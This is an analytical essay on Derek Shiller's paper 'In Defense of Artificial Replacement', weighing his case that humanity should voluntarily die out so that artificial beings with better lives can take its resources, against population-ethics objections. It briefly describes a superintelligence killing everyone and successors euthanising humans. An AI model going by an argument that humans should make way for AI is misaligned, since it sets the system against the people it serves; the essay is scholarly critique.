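# Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement": The Case for Replacing Humanity with Artificial Beings Who Live Better Lives

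## What Shiller proposes and how his argument runs

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a paper by the philosopher Derek Shiller, appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017 (volume 31, pages 393–399). Shiller argues that once people can create artificial beings whose lives go much better than ours, humanity should let itself die out and leave the planet's resources to them. He is now a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes the welfare of digital minds.

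Shiller's artificial beings are intelligent creatures that people design and build. He assumes that they are conscious and that their lives can go well or badly for them. His argument is about well-being, or how good a life is for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses accounts on which it is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whose value does not depend wholly on how one feels about them. Shiller does not pick one. He imagines artificial creatures who feel great joy, fall in love, write serious novels and enjoy mathematics, and their lives seem good on any of these accounts.

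Shiller also doesn't say that artificial beings would matter more than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish beings with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than the same interests in a human, from "super-beneficiaries", which are merely very efficient at turning resources such as land or electricity into well-being. Shiller's argument needs only super-beneficiaries, and fairly modest ones.

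### The thesis and its limits

Shiller calls his conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He argues that once we can design artificial creatures who live significantly better lives than humans do, and who get more out of the resources they use, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" so that those resources go to creating and sustaining them instead.

Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would die out through lower birth rates, without anyone being killed or committing suicide. People might have artificial offspring instead of biological ones, or each human generation might be much smaller than the last until none is left. Shiller rules out forcing the change on people who do not want it, and he would not bar anyone from having natural children, since a right to reproductive autonomy may leave that choice with each of us. The proposal therefore depends on persuasion. It would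 not have to persuade everyone, because a population that stays below replacement fertility eventually disappears even if some people go on having children. But if even one community kept its numbers up, humanity would survive, and Shiller offers no remedy for this.

Shiller neither affirms nor denies that we have an obligation to replace ourselves, and he allows that we may do nothing wrong by staying. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". This is much weaker than "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" suggests, and it is harder to refute, because showing that humans have every right to carry on would not show that he is mistaken.

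The philosopher Émile Torres, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species ends, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. The difference is roughly that between dying and being dead, and a person can dread one without dreading the other. Shiller's thesis applies only if Going Extinct is gentle. In that case, he holds that Being Extinct is better than carrying on, provided that beings with better lives have taken our place.

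The proviso about successors separates Shiller from antinatalism, the view that procreation is wrong. As Torres explains, David Benatar, antinatalism's best-known defender, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but condemns a "killing-extinction". He and Shiller therefore largely agree about how humanity should end, but for nearly opposite reasons. Benatar thinks that every new life harms the one who lives it, whereas Shiller wants a planet full of new lives and thinks that humans are taking up the room for them. Shiller does cite Benatar, but only to support the claim that human lives have been hard. In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, an essay for Truthdig (2025), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Shiller favours terminal extinction without final extinction.

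Shiller's thesis does not support a violent AI takeover like the one Torres describes, in which a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth within a week and then harvests the atoms in their bodies. The process would be as bad as any process could be, and the story gives no reason to think that anyone's life goes well afterwards. People understandably confuse the two, because Shiller opens his paper with the worry that we may fail to control machines smarter than ourselves, and says there is "something selfish about this fear". In the Truthdig essay, Torres goes further and predicts that our successors, finding us a drain on resources, would have good reason to euthanise us. Shiller does make the point about resources, but Torres adds the euthanasia, which Shiller's provisos exclude.

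Murilo Vilaça, in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), complains that Torres gives no clear criteria for a broader sorting of views about extinction into three main camps, but this complaint doesn't undermine the distinction between the process and the state of extinction. Torres notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that some writers use "humanity" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. On that usage, Shiller's future might involve no human extinction, but Shiller means the end of the human race in the ordinary sense.

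### The argument, premise by premise

Shiller does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, consciousness included.
2. We will be able to leave out human vices and frailties, so that artificial beings have significantly better lives than humans.
3. Artificial beings would use finite resources more efficiently than humans do.
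4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs us comparatively little, even if doing so changes who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
5. Humanity can die out at comparatively little cost to the people then alive.
6. Nothing weighty and irreplaceable goes out of the world with humanity.

Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should replace ourselves with them.

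Shiller supports these premises to very different degrees. He openly assumes that we can build minds like ours and leave our vices out of them. He argues at some length for the Future Beneficence Principle, on the ground that anyone who thinks it wrong to harm future generations for our own small gain has no good reason to reject it. He gives a few sentences to the claim that the living would sacrifice little. He defends the claims about better lives, efficiency and irreplaceable value mostly late in the paper, in replies to objections.

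Shiller's argument is similar in structure to Julian Savulescu's earlier principle of Procreative Beneficence, which holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Shiller includes artificial offspring among the candidates and adds that being made of silicon is morally irrelevant.

Shiller's case for replacing humans depends on the premise about efficiency, which is easy to overlook. He argues that land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite, and that whatever sustains a human could do more good sustaining an artificial being. Without that claim, he could argue for creating artificial beings with wonderful lives alongside humans, but not yet for replacing anyone.

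### Would their lives be better?

Shiller expects artificial beings to live better lives than ours mainly because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. We age, our joints hurt, our minds dull, and we die. We have desires that nothing could satisfy, give in to temptations we later regret, and are cruel to one another and biased against outsiders. Shiller thinks that none of this is inevitable for an intelligent being, and that a designer could simply leave it out.

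Shulman and Bostrom, writing three years later, add that evolution has limited our pleasures. Hunger regulates how much we enjoy food, and boredom dulls any pleasure we repeat. They also suggest why human pain may be more extreme than human pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction nearly as much, so evolution favored more intense pain than pleasure. Engineers designing artificial beings would not be under this evolutionary pressure.

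On some accounts of well-being, creating artificial beings whose lives go well seems almost too easy. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if a life goes well when its owner gets what it wants, one could build a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Versions of the account that exclude silly preferences would probably exclude this one. Still, the case should trouble defenders of replacement. Hardly anyone would hand over the planet to a population of such minds, but a designer with the wrong theory of well-being might create something similar and believe it to be utopia.

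Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection makes lives better. A person who is always healthy, rational and successful may miss some of the depth that makes a life worth having. Achievements may also be valuable because they are difficult, and a perfect being would find nothing difficult. Shiller agrees that overcoming obstacles improves a life, that a worthwhile obstacle may need to carry a real chance of failure, and that obstacles from outside may be worth more than ones we set ourselves.

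He then replies that the objection depends on one of two further claims, both doubtful. The first is that human lives are already close to the best mix of ease and hardship. That would be an astonishing coincidence, since there is no obvious reason why the ideal lifespan for an intelligent creature should be the one humans have. We also don't act as if we believed it. Parents do not teach their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more later. The second claim is that designers could not give artificial beings the imperfections that help. But if designers can choose any traits they like, they can choose mortality, a weakness for gambling, or a neurotic streak that ruins most love affairs.

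I think the point about coincidence succeeds, though it shows only that some change would be an improvement, not that the improvement would be large. The point about design is weaker. Shiller himself says that the choice of traits is ours "by assumption", so this half of the reply restates the premise under attack. That premise gives us the power to install any trait, but the reply also requires us to know which traits to install. People have argued about the good life for a very long time without settling how much hardship belongs in it.

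The example of the parents also creates a problem for Shiller's argument. If some hardships improve a life, designers must deliberately inflict them on their artificial children, which he says no sensible parent does. Even if designers installed only the useful hardships, as Shiller could reply, someone would have to decide that a creature will fail at love for its own good, a decision nobody makes when hardships come from evolution.

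Even if designers could make artificial beings with much better lives than ours, they might not do so. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad collected experts' views on whether anyone will build minds whose capacity for welfare vastly exceeds ours. Sceptics among the experts saw little commercial reason to build such minds and doubted that it could happen within ten years of the first digital mind. Some doubted that a welfare capacity a thousand times greater than a human's even makes sense. That last doubt is not a problem for Shiller, who needs only lives that are significantly better than ours. It is harder for him to answer their point that more intelligence may bring more sophisticated behaviour without a proportionate gain in the capacity for well-being, since progress in AI would then not automatically lead to better lives.

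In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller forecasts that in the median case most digital minds in the coming decades will be consumer products, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. He defines these minds by observable traits such as stable goals and personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Companies will presumably design them to please customers. Shulman and Bostrom add that economic pressure could encourage deleting obsolete minds to run newer ones on the same hardware, which would mean enormous numbers of very short lives. The arrival of artificial minds would therefore not by itself satisfy the thesis's condition, and a society could easily build the wrong ones. This doesn't refute the thesis, which concerns beings of a good design.

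### Would they use resources more efficiently?

The second objection in the paper is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Medicine has advanced enormously in a century and may do so again. We might cure disease, put off death and edit out the worst of our psychology, and we would then not need successors.

The first part of Shiller's reply is that repairing humans is harder than building new beings from scratch. Nobody designed the human body to be easy to fix. Who we are depends on complex interactions between genes and environment, so removing one flaw may create a larger one elsewhere. He adds that we are moving faster towards artificial intelligence than towards a cure for our bad traits. That part of the forecast has held up well. In 2017 he guessed that machines would equal us in all dimensions of cognition by the end of the century, and in his 2026 report he allows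 that artificial general intelligence might arrive within a few years.

Shulman and Bostrom give the reply some independent support. They say that changing the balance of pleasure and pain in a living human might take brain surgery or elaborate drug regimes, and that a radical change might destroy the person's identity or features of human nature that we value. But they also expect the technology for greatly improving human happiness to arrive shortly before or after mature machine intelligence. If they are right, we could improve humans at about the same time as we could replace them, and the difficulty of improving them would be a reason for patience.

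The argument therefore depends on the second part of the reply, that even perfected humans would use a lot of resources. Our bodies need a certain number of calories, and we have turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland to supply them. We also like space and property, and a large human population has been a catastrophe for the environment. The same planet could support many more artificial beings if they needed no organic food.

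This partly answers the objection and partly repeats the premise about efficiency. The facts about farmland are evidence that humans use a lot of resources, but Shiller gives no estimate of what an artificial life would use. Shulman and Bostrom do somewhat better. They expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than a human brain and body, and they note that virtual goods tend to cost less than housing and transport. To show what would be at stake, they imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one, though they offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. They also mention people who might be "uploaded" and continue as digital minds themselves. Shiller does not discuss this possibility, and his point about the resources human bodies need does not apply to people who have given up their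 bodies.

The meaning of "efficient" is also somewhat unclear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, accuses Shulman and Bostrom of conflating the idea that each digital individual converts resources into its own well-being better than a human does with the idea that there will be a great many digital individuals. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for humans and AI, considers and rejects an argument for replacement based on the second idea, that we should make way because many contented digital minds could live on what one human consumes. The paper likens this to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a billion people who flourish.

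Shiller's thesis requires that artificial beings have better lives than humans and also use resources more efficiently. If both hold, the planet could support at least as many artificial beings as humans, each with a better life, so nobody has to choose between better lives and more lives. But the same beings must meet both conditions, and minds that run on few resources may not be capable of long friendships, real freedom or experiences worth writing novels about. Shiller never shows that one design could meet both conditions, and his whole case for replacement over coexistence depends on it.

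His later work complicates the premise in two more ways. Comparing efficiency requires counting the minds that a given machine supports. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?* (2025), Shiller considers clusters of processors that interweave the computations behind many separate chats. If such computations can produce consciousness at all, he finds it equally coherent to say that the cluster houses many minds or that it houses at most one, and he sees no clear way to decide. The measured efficiency of artificial life could vary enormously depending on the answer.

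The other complication is scarcity. In the 2026 report, Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that demand for them will matter more. He projects hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If he is right, humans will not crowd out digital minds in the next few decades, and the premise about efficiency gives us no reason to replace ourselves in the meantime. A society that set out to fill the Earth with good artificial lives would presumably run short of some resource eventually, and the 2017 paper is about that case.

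### The animals

In a footnote, Shiller mentions a stronger thesis that he considers "about as plausible" as the one he defends, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources it uses to artificial creatures as well. He says that wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives and that the natural environment depends on an immense amount of suffering. He concedes that any duty to intervene in nature is controversial, but thinks it would be good to replace the animals' lives with lives of optimal well-being.

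The footnote follows fairly naturally from the main argument. If what matters is how much well-being a given stock of resources produces, then deer are as open to replacement as humans, and probably more so. But the provisos that make replacing humans bearable do not apply to deer, since nobody can persuade deer to have fewer fawns. Shiller does not say how the eradication would be carried out, and it is hard to think of a method that would count as voluntary. The footnote also fits poorly with his reply to a later objection about diversity, where he counts the return of land to its natural state as a point in favour of replacement.

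### Reading the argument backwards

Shiller expects most people to reject his thesis. In his conclusion, he says the central argument may be read as a *reductio* of its assumptions, that is, an argument that at least one of them is false because together they lead to something unacceptable. A reader who finds the Artificial Replacement Thesis absurd can therefore accept the reasoning, but should say which assumption is false.

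Shiller names three points where readers might naturally resist his argument, but they don't include his claims about better lives and efficiency, which the paper supports least.

A sceptic might hold that nobody can create an artificial mind, or that we could never know that we had. Shiller finds this very reasonable, especially the second claim. But he thinks it is a risky objection to rely on for anyone who finds his conclusion abhorrent, because it doesn't address the moral question. Better science could remove the doubt, and the sceptic would then have no objection left.

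One might also maintain that humanity has an irreplaceable value. Shiller admits that he may have overlooked one. The only candidate he adds here is naturalness, meaning being produced by undirected natural forces. Artificial beings lack it by definition, but he thinks it is *ad hoc* to treat it as a chief virtue.

The remaining option is to deny that we owe future generations very much. Philosophers have defended versions of this view in response to the puzzle of how our choices can wrong people who would not otherwise have existed. Shiller finds it interesting but calls it extreme and says it has few adherents.

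## Whether we owe better lives to beings who need never exist

Shiller wants us to give something up for beings who do not exist and never will if we refuse. Many philosophers think we don't owe them this, because nobody would be around to complain if we refused. Shiller replies that the same reasoning would excuse us for wrecking the climate.

### The non-identity problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the usual illustration, which comes from Derek Parfit. A community must choose between conserving its natural resources and depleting them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that, although their lives will still be worth living. Depletion seems plainly wrong, yet it is hard to say whom the community has wronged. Each of us comes from a particular egg and sperm, so even a short delay in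 conception would almost certainly have produced somebody else. Conservation would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and after two centuries the population would consist of entirely different people. Those who suffer from depletion therefore can't say that conservation would have been better for them, because without depletion they would never have existed.

This is a problem because many of us also believe, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Anyone who holds this person-affecting view and accepts the facts about conception seems forced to conclude that depletion isn't bad. One solution is to adopt an impersonal view, on which a future can be better because it contains better lives, even if it is better for nobody in particular. Many consequentialists adopted this view as soon as they saw the problem.

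Replacing humanity is also a non-identity case, and a clearer one than a change in energy policy. The policy change would very probably alter who will exist, but replacement is certain to, because an artificial being could not have been the human child whose place it takes.

### From not harming to benefiting

Shiller begins with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, according to which we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will exist. Most readers will accept this because of cases like climate change. He then compares it with the Future Beneficence Principle, according to which we should make future lives much better when we can do so with little sacrifice, and argues that no difference between the two principles matters.

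One candidate is the distinction between doing and allowing. If we enrich ourselves by polluting, we make future lives worse, whereas if we decline to make a sacrifice, we merely let them be worse than they might have been. Shiller calls this distinction "highly suspect". He thinks its appeal comes from a different distinction, between the consequences we intend and those we only foresee, and neither of his principles mentions intentions. This argument is very brief and unlikely to trouble a defender of the distinction. A stronger objection, which Shiller doesn't make, is that having human children is itself something we do, so the distinction may not favour people who fill the planet with humans when happier beings could have lived there.

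Another candidate is the difference between lowering well-being and failing to raise it. Applying it requires a baseline. A thief who takes you from 60 to 50 has lowered your well-being, but distant future people have no baseline until we choose, because our choice settles whether they exist. A rule against lowering their well-being can then only be a rule against choosing the future with less of it, which is also a rule in favour of choosing the future with more. In a footnote, Shiller considers using the path history is already on as the baseline, and replies that there may be no such path when everything depends on what we decide. He could have added that our present path involves burning a great deal of fossil fuel, so a rule against departing from it would excuse people whom the Nonmaleficence Principle ought to condemn.

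Shiller's remaining argument is about policy. Nearly every large-scale policy will have both good and bad effects in the far future. If we had special reasons to avoid the bad effects but no reason to bring about the good ones, we could justify hardly any policy, even when the good far exceeded the bad. He concludes that benefits to future people must carry some weight.

The better lives of future beings must therefore carry some weight, but that weight might be limited. Theron Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that can require us to do something from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. On this view, happiness could justify a policy that also has some bad effects, without obliging anyone to produce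 more happiness. The argument about policy therefore isn't enough to establish the Future Beneficence Principle.

Shiller also doesn't commit to an explanation of why it is wrong to harm the future. He mentions a few, but thinks that his two principles are either both true or both false, whichever explanation is right. But if depletion is wrong because it leaves people below some decent minimum, we would have a duty not to leave our successors in misery or want, but no duty to give them the best lives that anyone could have. Humans who live decently could go on having children who live decently, even if artificial beings would have been happier.

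How well this works depends on where the minimum lies. It has to be higher than the point at which life becomes worth living, because Parfit stipulates that the victims of depletion are above that point. The higher it is, the more easily Shiller can argue that many human lives fall short of it. The minimum also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose it is 40, and if we chose depletion, future people's welfare would be 50 instead of 90 and we would gain only a few years of cheap petrol. Many people would still think we ought to conserve. If they are right, a minimum can't be the whole explanation. But the intuition is weaker here than in Parfit's original case, and someone who doesn't share it can accept the Nonmaleficence Principle where there is real deprivation and reject the Beneficence Principle altogether.

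### Which children, and how many

Julian Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence would support replacement more directly. Savulescu was thinking of medical choices in ordinary human reproduction, where parents might avoid having a child with traits that would make its life go worse. Shiller admits in a footnote that this principle would mostly suffice for his argument. He prefers his own because he thinks our reasons for replacement come from all later generations, not just the next one. If artificial beings could sustain a utopia indefinitely, the benefits would keep accumulating, while the transition would burden only the last few generations of humans.

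Procreative Beneficence is also limited to parents who are going to have a child and must choose which one, so their choice affects who exists but not how many. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Parfit discussed a similar principle, called Q, that applies only when one person would take another's place. Under Q, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. A person might well accept Q and nothing stronger, since it is enough to condemn depletion (at least where numbers stay the same) and avoids the harder questions about how large a population should be. But replacement would probably change how many exist, in which case Q would not apply.

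This is less of an obstacle than it looks. If Shiller is right about quality and efficiency, then for any future population that includes humans, we could have artificial beings in those humans' places, and by Q the population with humans is worse. Setting aside the harm to people now alive, every future that contains new humans is then worse than some available future without them. Shiller doesn't argue this way, but he could, and he would then avoid a dispute about population size.

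The change from human to artificial children is harder to deal with. Philosophers tested principles like Q on cases such as Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl, who would have a better-off child if she waited several years. In these cases one human child takes the place of another. Someone could accept that the girl should wait but deny that a couple who want a baby should be just as willing to have a machine. That denial is hard to justify if only the child's well-being matters. If being human also matters, the objection is about the value of humanity and has little to do with what we owe to possible people.

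### Ten people and their successors

Suppose that ten people are alive. Each will have a welfare level of 60 if humanity continues and 58 if it is replaced by artificial beings. The same resources will then support either ten future humans at 50 or thirty artificial beings at 90.

| What we count | Humanity continues | Artificial beings take over |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being of everyone | 1,100 | 3,280 |
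| Average well-being of everyone | 55 | 82 |
| Total well-being of the ten people already alive | 600 | 580 |

Replacement is much better if we judge by total or average welfare. If the choice makes the same difference in each of ten successive generations, the total gain is 22,000, against a single loss of 20, which is why later generations matter so much to Shiller. Both measures have well-known problems. Judging by the total leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which here means that we should prefer three thousand artificial beings at 1 each to the thirty at 90. Judging by the average implies that we should not add a very happy child to a population that is happier still. But these problems arise in other cases, since the artificial beings here are both better off and more numerous.

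On a narrow person-affecting view, only the bottom row counts. Replacement costs the living 20 and benefits nobody, so we should reject it.

Jan Narveson gave the classic argument for counting this way in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to increase, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will be happier, so the announcement is a fraud. Narveson thinks we commit the same fraud when we say that having a happy child increases happiness. Nobody else becomes happier as a direct result, and the child is not happier than it was. He also compares having children to making promises. We ought to keep our promises, but it doesn't follow that we ought to make as many as possible.

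Narveson comes close to Shiller's argument and treats it as absurd. He argues that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child who we knew would fall short, and "of how many people can't this be foreseen?" He concludes that there is no such duty, while Shiller concludes from much the same shortfall in human lives that we should make something better. But Narveson sees no moral point in the existence of a human race as such, and, as Torres notes, he finds nothing bad in our extinction if it results from people freely choosing not to have children.

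### When some lives are miserable

Narveson also argues that we have a duty not to have a child who we know would be miserable. We fail in a duty to relieve suffering only if somebody exists whose suffering we could have prevented. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child fail in this duty, but people without children cannot fail in it towards a child. Philosophers use the term "procreation asymmetry" for the view that a life's misery counts against creating it but its happiness does not count in favour.

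Now suppose one of the ten future humans has a life worth −30, which is worse than no life at all. If humanity continues, we count 600 for the living, −30 for the miserable person and nothing for the nine others, for a total of 570. If artificial beings take over, we count 580, so replacement is better by 10. Real human populations always include some people whose lives are terrible, so the asymmetry might seem to support Shiller's argument.

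But the thirty artificial lives added nothing to the 580. If the ten people would be just as well off without successors, having none would also score 580. If one of the artificial beings also fared at −30, replacement would fall to 550 and humanity should continue. Thirty beings also offer more chances for a life to go wrong than ten do, so on this way of counting, each artificial being's risk of misery would have to be well under a third of a human's for replacement to score higher.

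Few people who accept the asymmetry want to conclude that humanity should die out because one life in ten goes badly. Jacob Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* defends a version of it against the charge that it is unacceptably antinatalist. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* reuses material from one of his papers on why the asymmetry does not support antinatalism. An obvious repair is to let happy lives make up for miserable ones but count for nothing more, and Pummer's permitting reasons seem well suited to this. The nine humans at 50 could then justify the risk of creating the tenth, and humanity could carry on. Thirty happy artificial beings could justify the same kind of risk, but nobody would have to create them.

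### Reasons that depend on existing

Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, tries to explain the asymmetry. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by treating well-being as something to promote. People's well-being matters because people matter, so our reasons to give someone a good life are conditional on that person's existing. He compares this to climbing Mount Everest, where lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb, but having one is not a reason to climb. Similarly, if we create a person, their life should at least be worth living. If we know it would not be, we have a reason not to create them, but knowing that it would be gives us no reason to go ahead.

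Frick says that we have a reason to make it true that if we create someone, that person's life is worth living. We can do this by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. When such a life is impossible, we can do it only by creating nobody. Frick does not say that we acquire the reason only once we create someone, because it would then come too late to count against creating a hopelessly miserable child.

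Nothing so far supports Shiller, but Frick also adds a Selection Requirement to explain what is wrong in non-identity cases. It says that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create whoever would be better off. Other defenders of the asymmetry take similar positions. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a single explanation for both puzzles, and Pummer agrees that morality can require us to make the quality of future lives higher rather than lower. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, a later paper, Frick (2020) describes his theory as a middle way between narrow person-affecting views and views that add up everyone's well-being.

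The Selection Requirement makes it harder to use Frick against Shiller. A couple who are going to have a child, and can choose between a human with a welfare of 50 and an artificial being with a welfare of 90, would have a reason to choose the artificial one. If every couple acted on that reason, humanity would die out and artificial beings would take its place. The reason need not be decisive, since the couple may care a great deal about having a human child. The requirement also gives nobody a reason to have children, and it would not apply if everyone stopped having them.

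Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier attempts but are not satisfied with it. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick equivocates between two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern the people in them. Even if these criticisms succeed, they count against one defence of the asymmetry and not directly against the asymmetry itself.

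Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from coming into existence, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. Torres explains that extinction would then not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive.

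In the example, the ten people may let humanity end if all of them accept the drop from 60 to 58. If someone imposed the drop on them, they could object, and the thirty artificial beings who might exist would have no complaint to weigh against their objection. Contractualism therefore permits roughly what Shiller recommends if everyone is willing, but it gives no reason to do it. Shiller needs a reason because he thinks replacement would be good, not just permissible.

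### Is the opposing view extreme?

Shiller says that few philosophers deny that we owe much to the future, and he is right about some ways of denying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who go far toward denying it. David Heyd holds that creating a person cannot wrong that person, even if the life is miserable. David Boonin thinks that depleting resources is not wrong as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He suggests it seems wrong only because a low quality of life ordinarily does mean that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that these cases are different. This has convinced few people. It is hard to believe that we could escape blame for ruining the planet because we also changed when some people were conceived.

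But one can reject the Future Beneficence Principle without going that far. The asymmetry is enough, and it is not an extreme view. Bykvist and Campbell call it popular among non-utilitarian philosophers. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against the underlying intuition for almost fifteen years and admits he still feels its pull. Broome also observes that when we value safer roads, we count the people whose lives they save but not those people's descendants, whose total well-being would be far greater. One can think that depletion is seriously wrong, that we must not create miserable lives and that we have no reason to create happy ones. Whether these beliefs are compatible is a fair question, but Shiller can't dismiss them as rare.

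### What the last humans would lose

The example assumed that each living person would lose two points out of sixty through replacement. Shiller's argument depends on this loss being comparatively small, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given a strong reason to doubt that it would be.

John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* sets out Scheffler's two thought experiments. In the first, you know that you will live a long, normal life, but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would be devastating, even though nothing bad would happen to you. That reaction might just be grief for your children and friends, so in the second experiment the whole human race has become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet he expects much the same despair. He concludes that the value of our own lives depends heavily on a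 "collective afterlife", by which he means only that other people go on living after us. For example, a cure for cancer matters less if there will soon be nobody to cure. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler adds that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last.

The infertility case is uncomfortably close to what Shiller proposes, except that his last humans would have chosen their situation. Shiller concedes that one might imagine them in anguish, despair and loneliness, but replies that they would have the company of each other and of their artificial progeny. This is a good answer to the worry about loneliness, but a much weaker one to the despair that Scheffler describes, since the infertile people in Scheffler's case have each other's company too.

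If Scheffler is right and the ten people fall to 40 each instead of 58, replacement still produces more total well-being, 3,100 compared with 1,100, but the loss to the living grows from 20 to 200. That loss is small compared with the gain of 2,200 in later lives, but each of the ten loses a third of their well-being, which is a great deal to ask of anyone.

Danaher supplies a better reply than Shiller's own. In the infertility case, we despair over the end of people we have no personal connection to, so biological parenthood can't be what matters. Danaher thinks we need successors with values, interests and projects similar to ours, whether or not they share our genes. Artificial offspring could continue our science, art and moral causes, and might do so better, since they would tire less easily, resist disease and survive interstellar travel. He changes the doomsday case so that the next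 generation consists entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and expects us to feel similar dismay at their destruction.

Perhaps we would, but this shows only that we would rather have artificial successors than none, not that we would be as content with them as with human ones. Danaher also wants the successors' abilities to be within or slightly beyond the normal human range, because drastically different beings might not care about our projects. Shiller wants lives that are as good as possible, in beings far more varied than humans. As artificial beings become less like us, their lives may get better, but they may also be less of a comfort to the people who made way for them.

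Danaher is content for people to have artificial offspring alongside biological ones, rather than instead of them. His argument is about what artificial offspring would do for the meaning of our lives, not how good their own lives would be, so even someone with a narrow person-affecting view could accept it. If having artificial successors raised the ten people from 60 to 65, that would be a reason to create those successors. But people could enjoy this benefit and still have human children, so it gives them no reason to stop having them.

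## Whether humanity is worth keeping even if something better could take its place

Even if we owe nothing to possible people, we might still think humanity itself is worth keeping, just as we can want an old church to survive without wanting more churches. Shiller considers this idea only as an objection about diversity, which is a fairly weak version of it.

### Diversity and the token population

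The objection is that humans make the world more varied, which is good even if our lives are worse than they could be. We try to save gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales even though their lives may be less valuable than ours, and we don't think we should eradicate them and settle where they live. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical artificial creatures covered the Earth, however good their lives, but he gives four replies to the objection.

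Shiller first argues that artificial beings could be more diverse than we are. Humans have much the same bodies, goals and interests, while designers could create far more varied forms with the same resources. Designers could do this, but those who want the best possible lives have a reason not to, because if some designs lead to better lives than others, every departure from the best ones reduces well-being. Copying is also the easy way to make digital minds, and Shulman and Bostrom list fast, exact reproduction first among the advantages of digital minds over humans. And adding some humans would make any artificial population, however varied, more varied.

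Someone might defend keeping humanity on the grounds that only natural diversity is valuable. Shiller has trouble sympathising with this, and he points out that humanity has done enormous damage to natural diversity. He thinks it would be better to have a large artificial population on part of the Earth, and return the rest to nature, than to carry on as we are. But a much smaller human population could also return most of the Earth to nature, so the damage is a reason to reduce the human population but not to eliminate it.

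Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity. He compares this to disability, where we can value having disabled people in a population without thinking it is permissible to disable anyone. The comparison is poor because disabling someone leaves that person worse off, while the non-identity problem makes it very hard to say whom we treat unfairly by creating a human child.

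Shiller's last reply is that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. If a species is worth preserving, he thinks it is unlikely to matter whether we preserve more than a few of its members. He calls this consistent with the spirit of his proposal, but it gives up the complete extinction that the Artificial Replacement Thesis recommends. It also conflicts with his reply about fairness, because if it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity, it is unfair to create the token humans. Shiller would do better to drop the point about fairness and keep the token humans, since the stronger arguments for preserving humanity don't require very many of us either.

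### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, "even in the face of replacing it by something of greater value". This bias does not depend on valuing variety. Cohen describes two attitudes behind it. We can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. We can also value it because of its special relation to us. A parent may keep a child's drawing for either reason, and would not swap it for a better drawing by somebody else's child.

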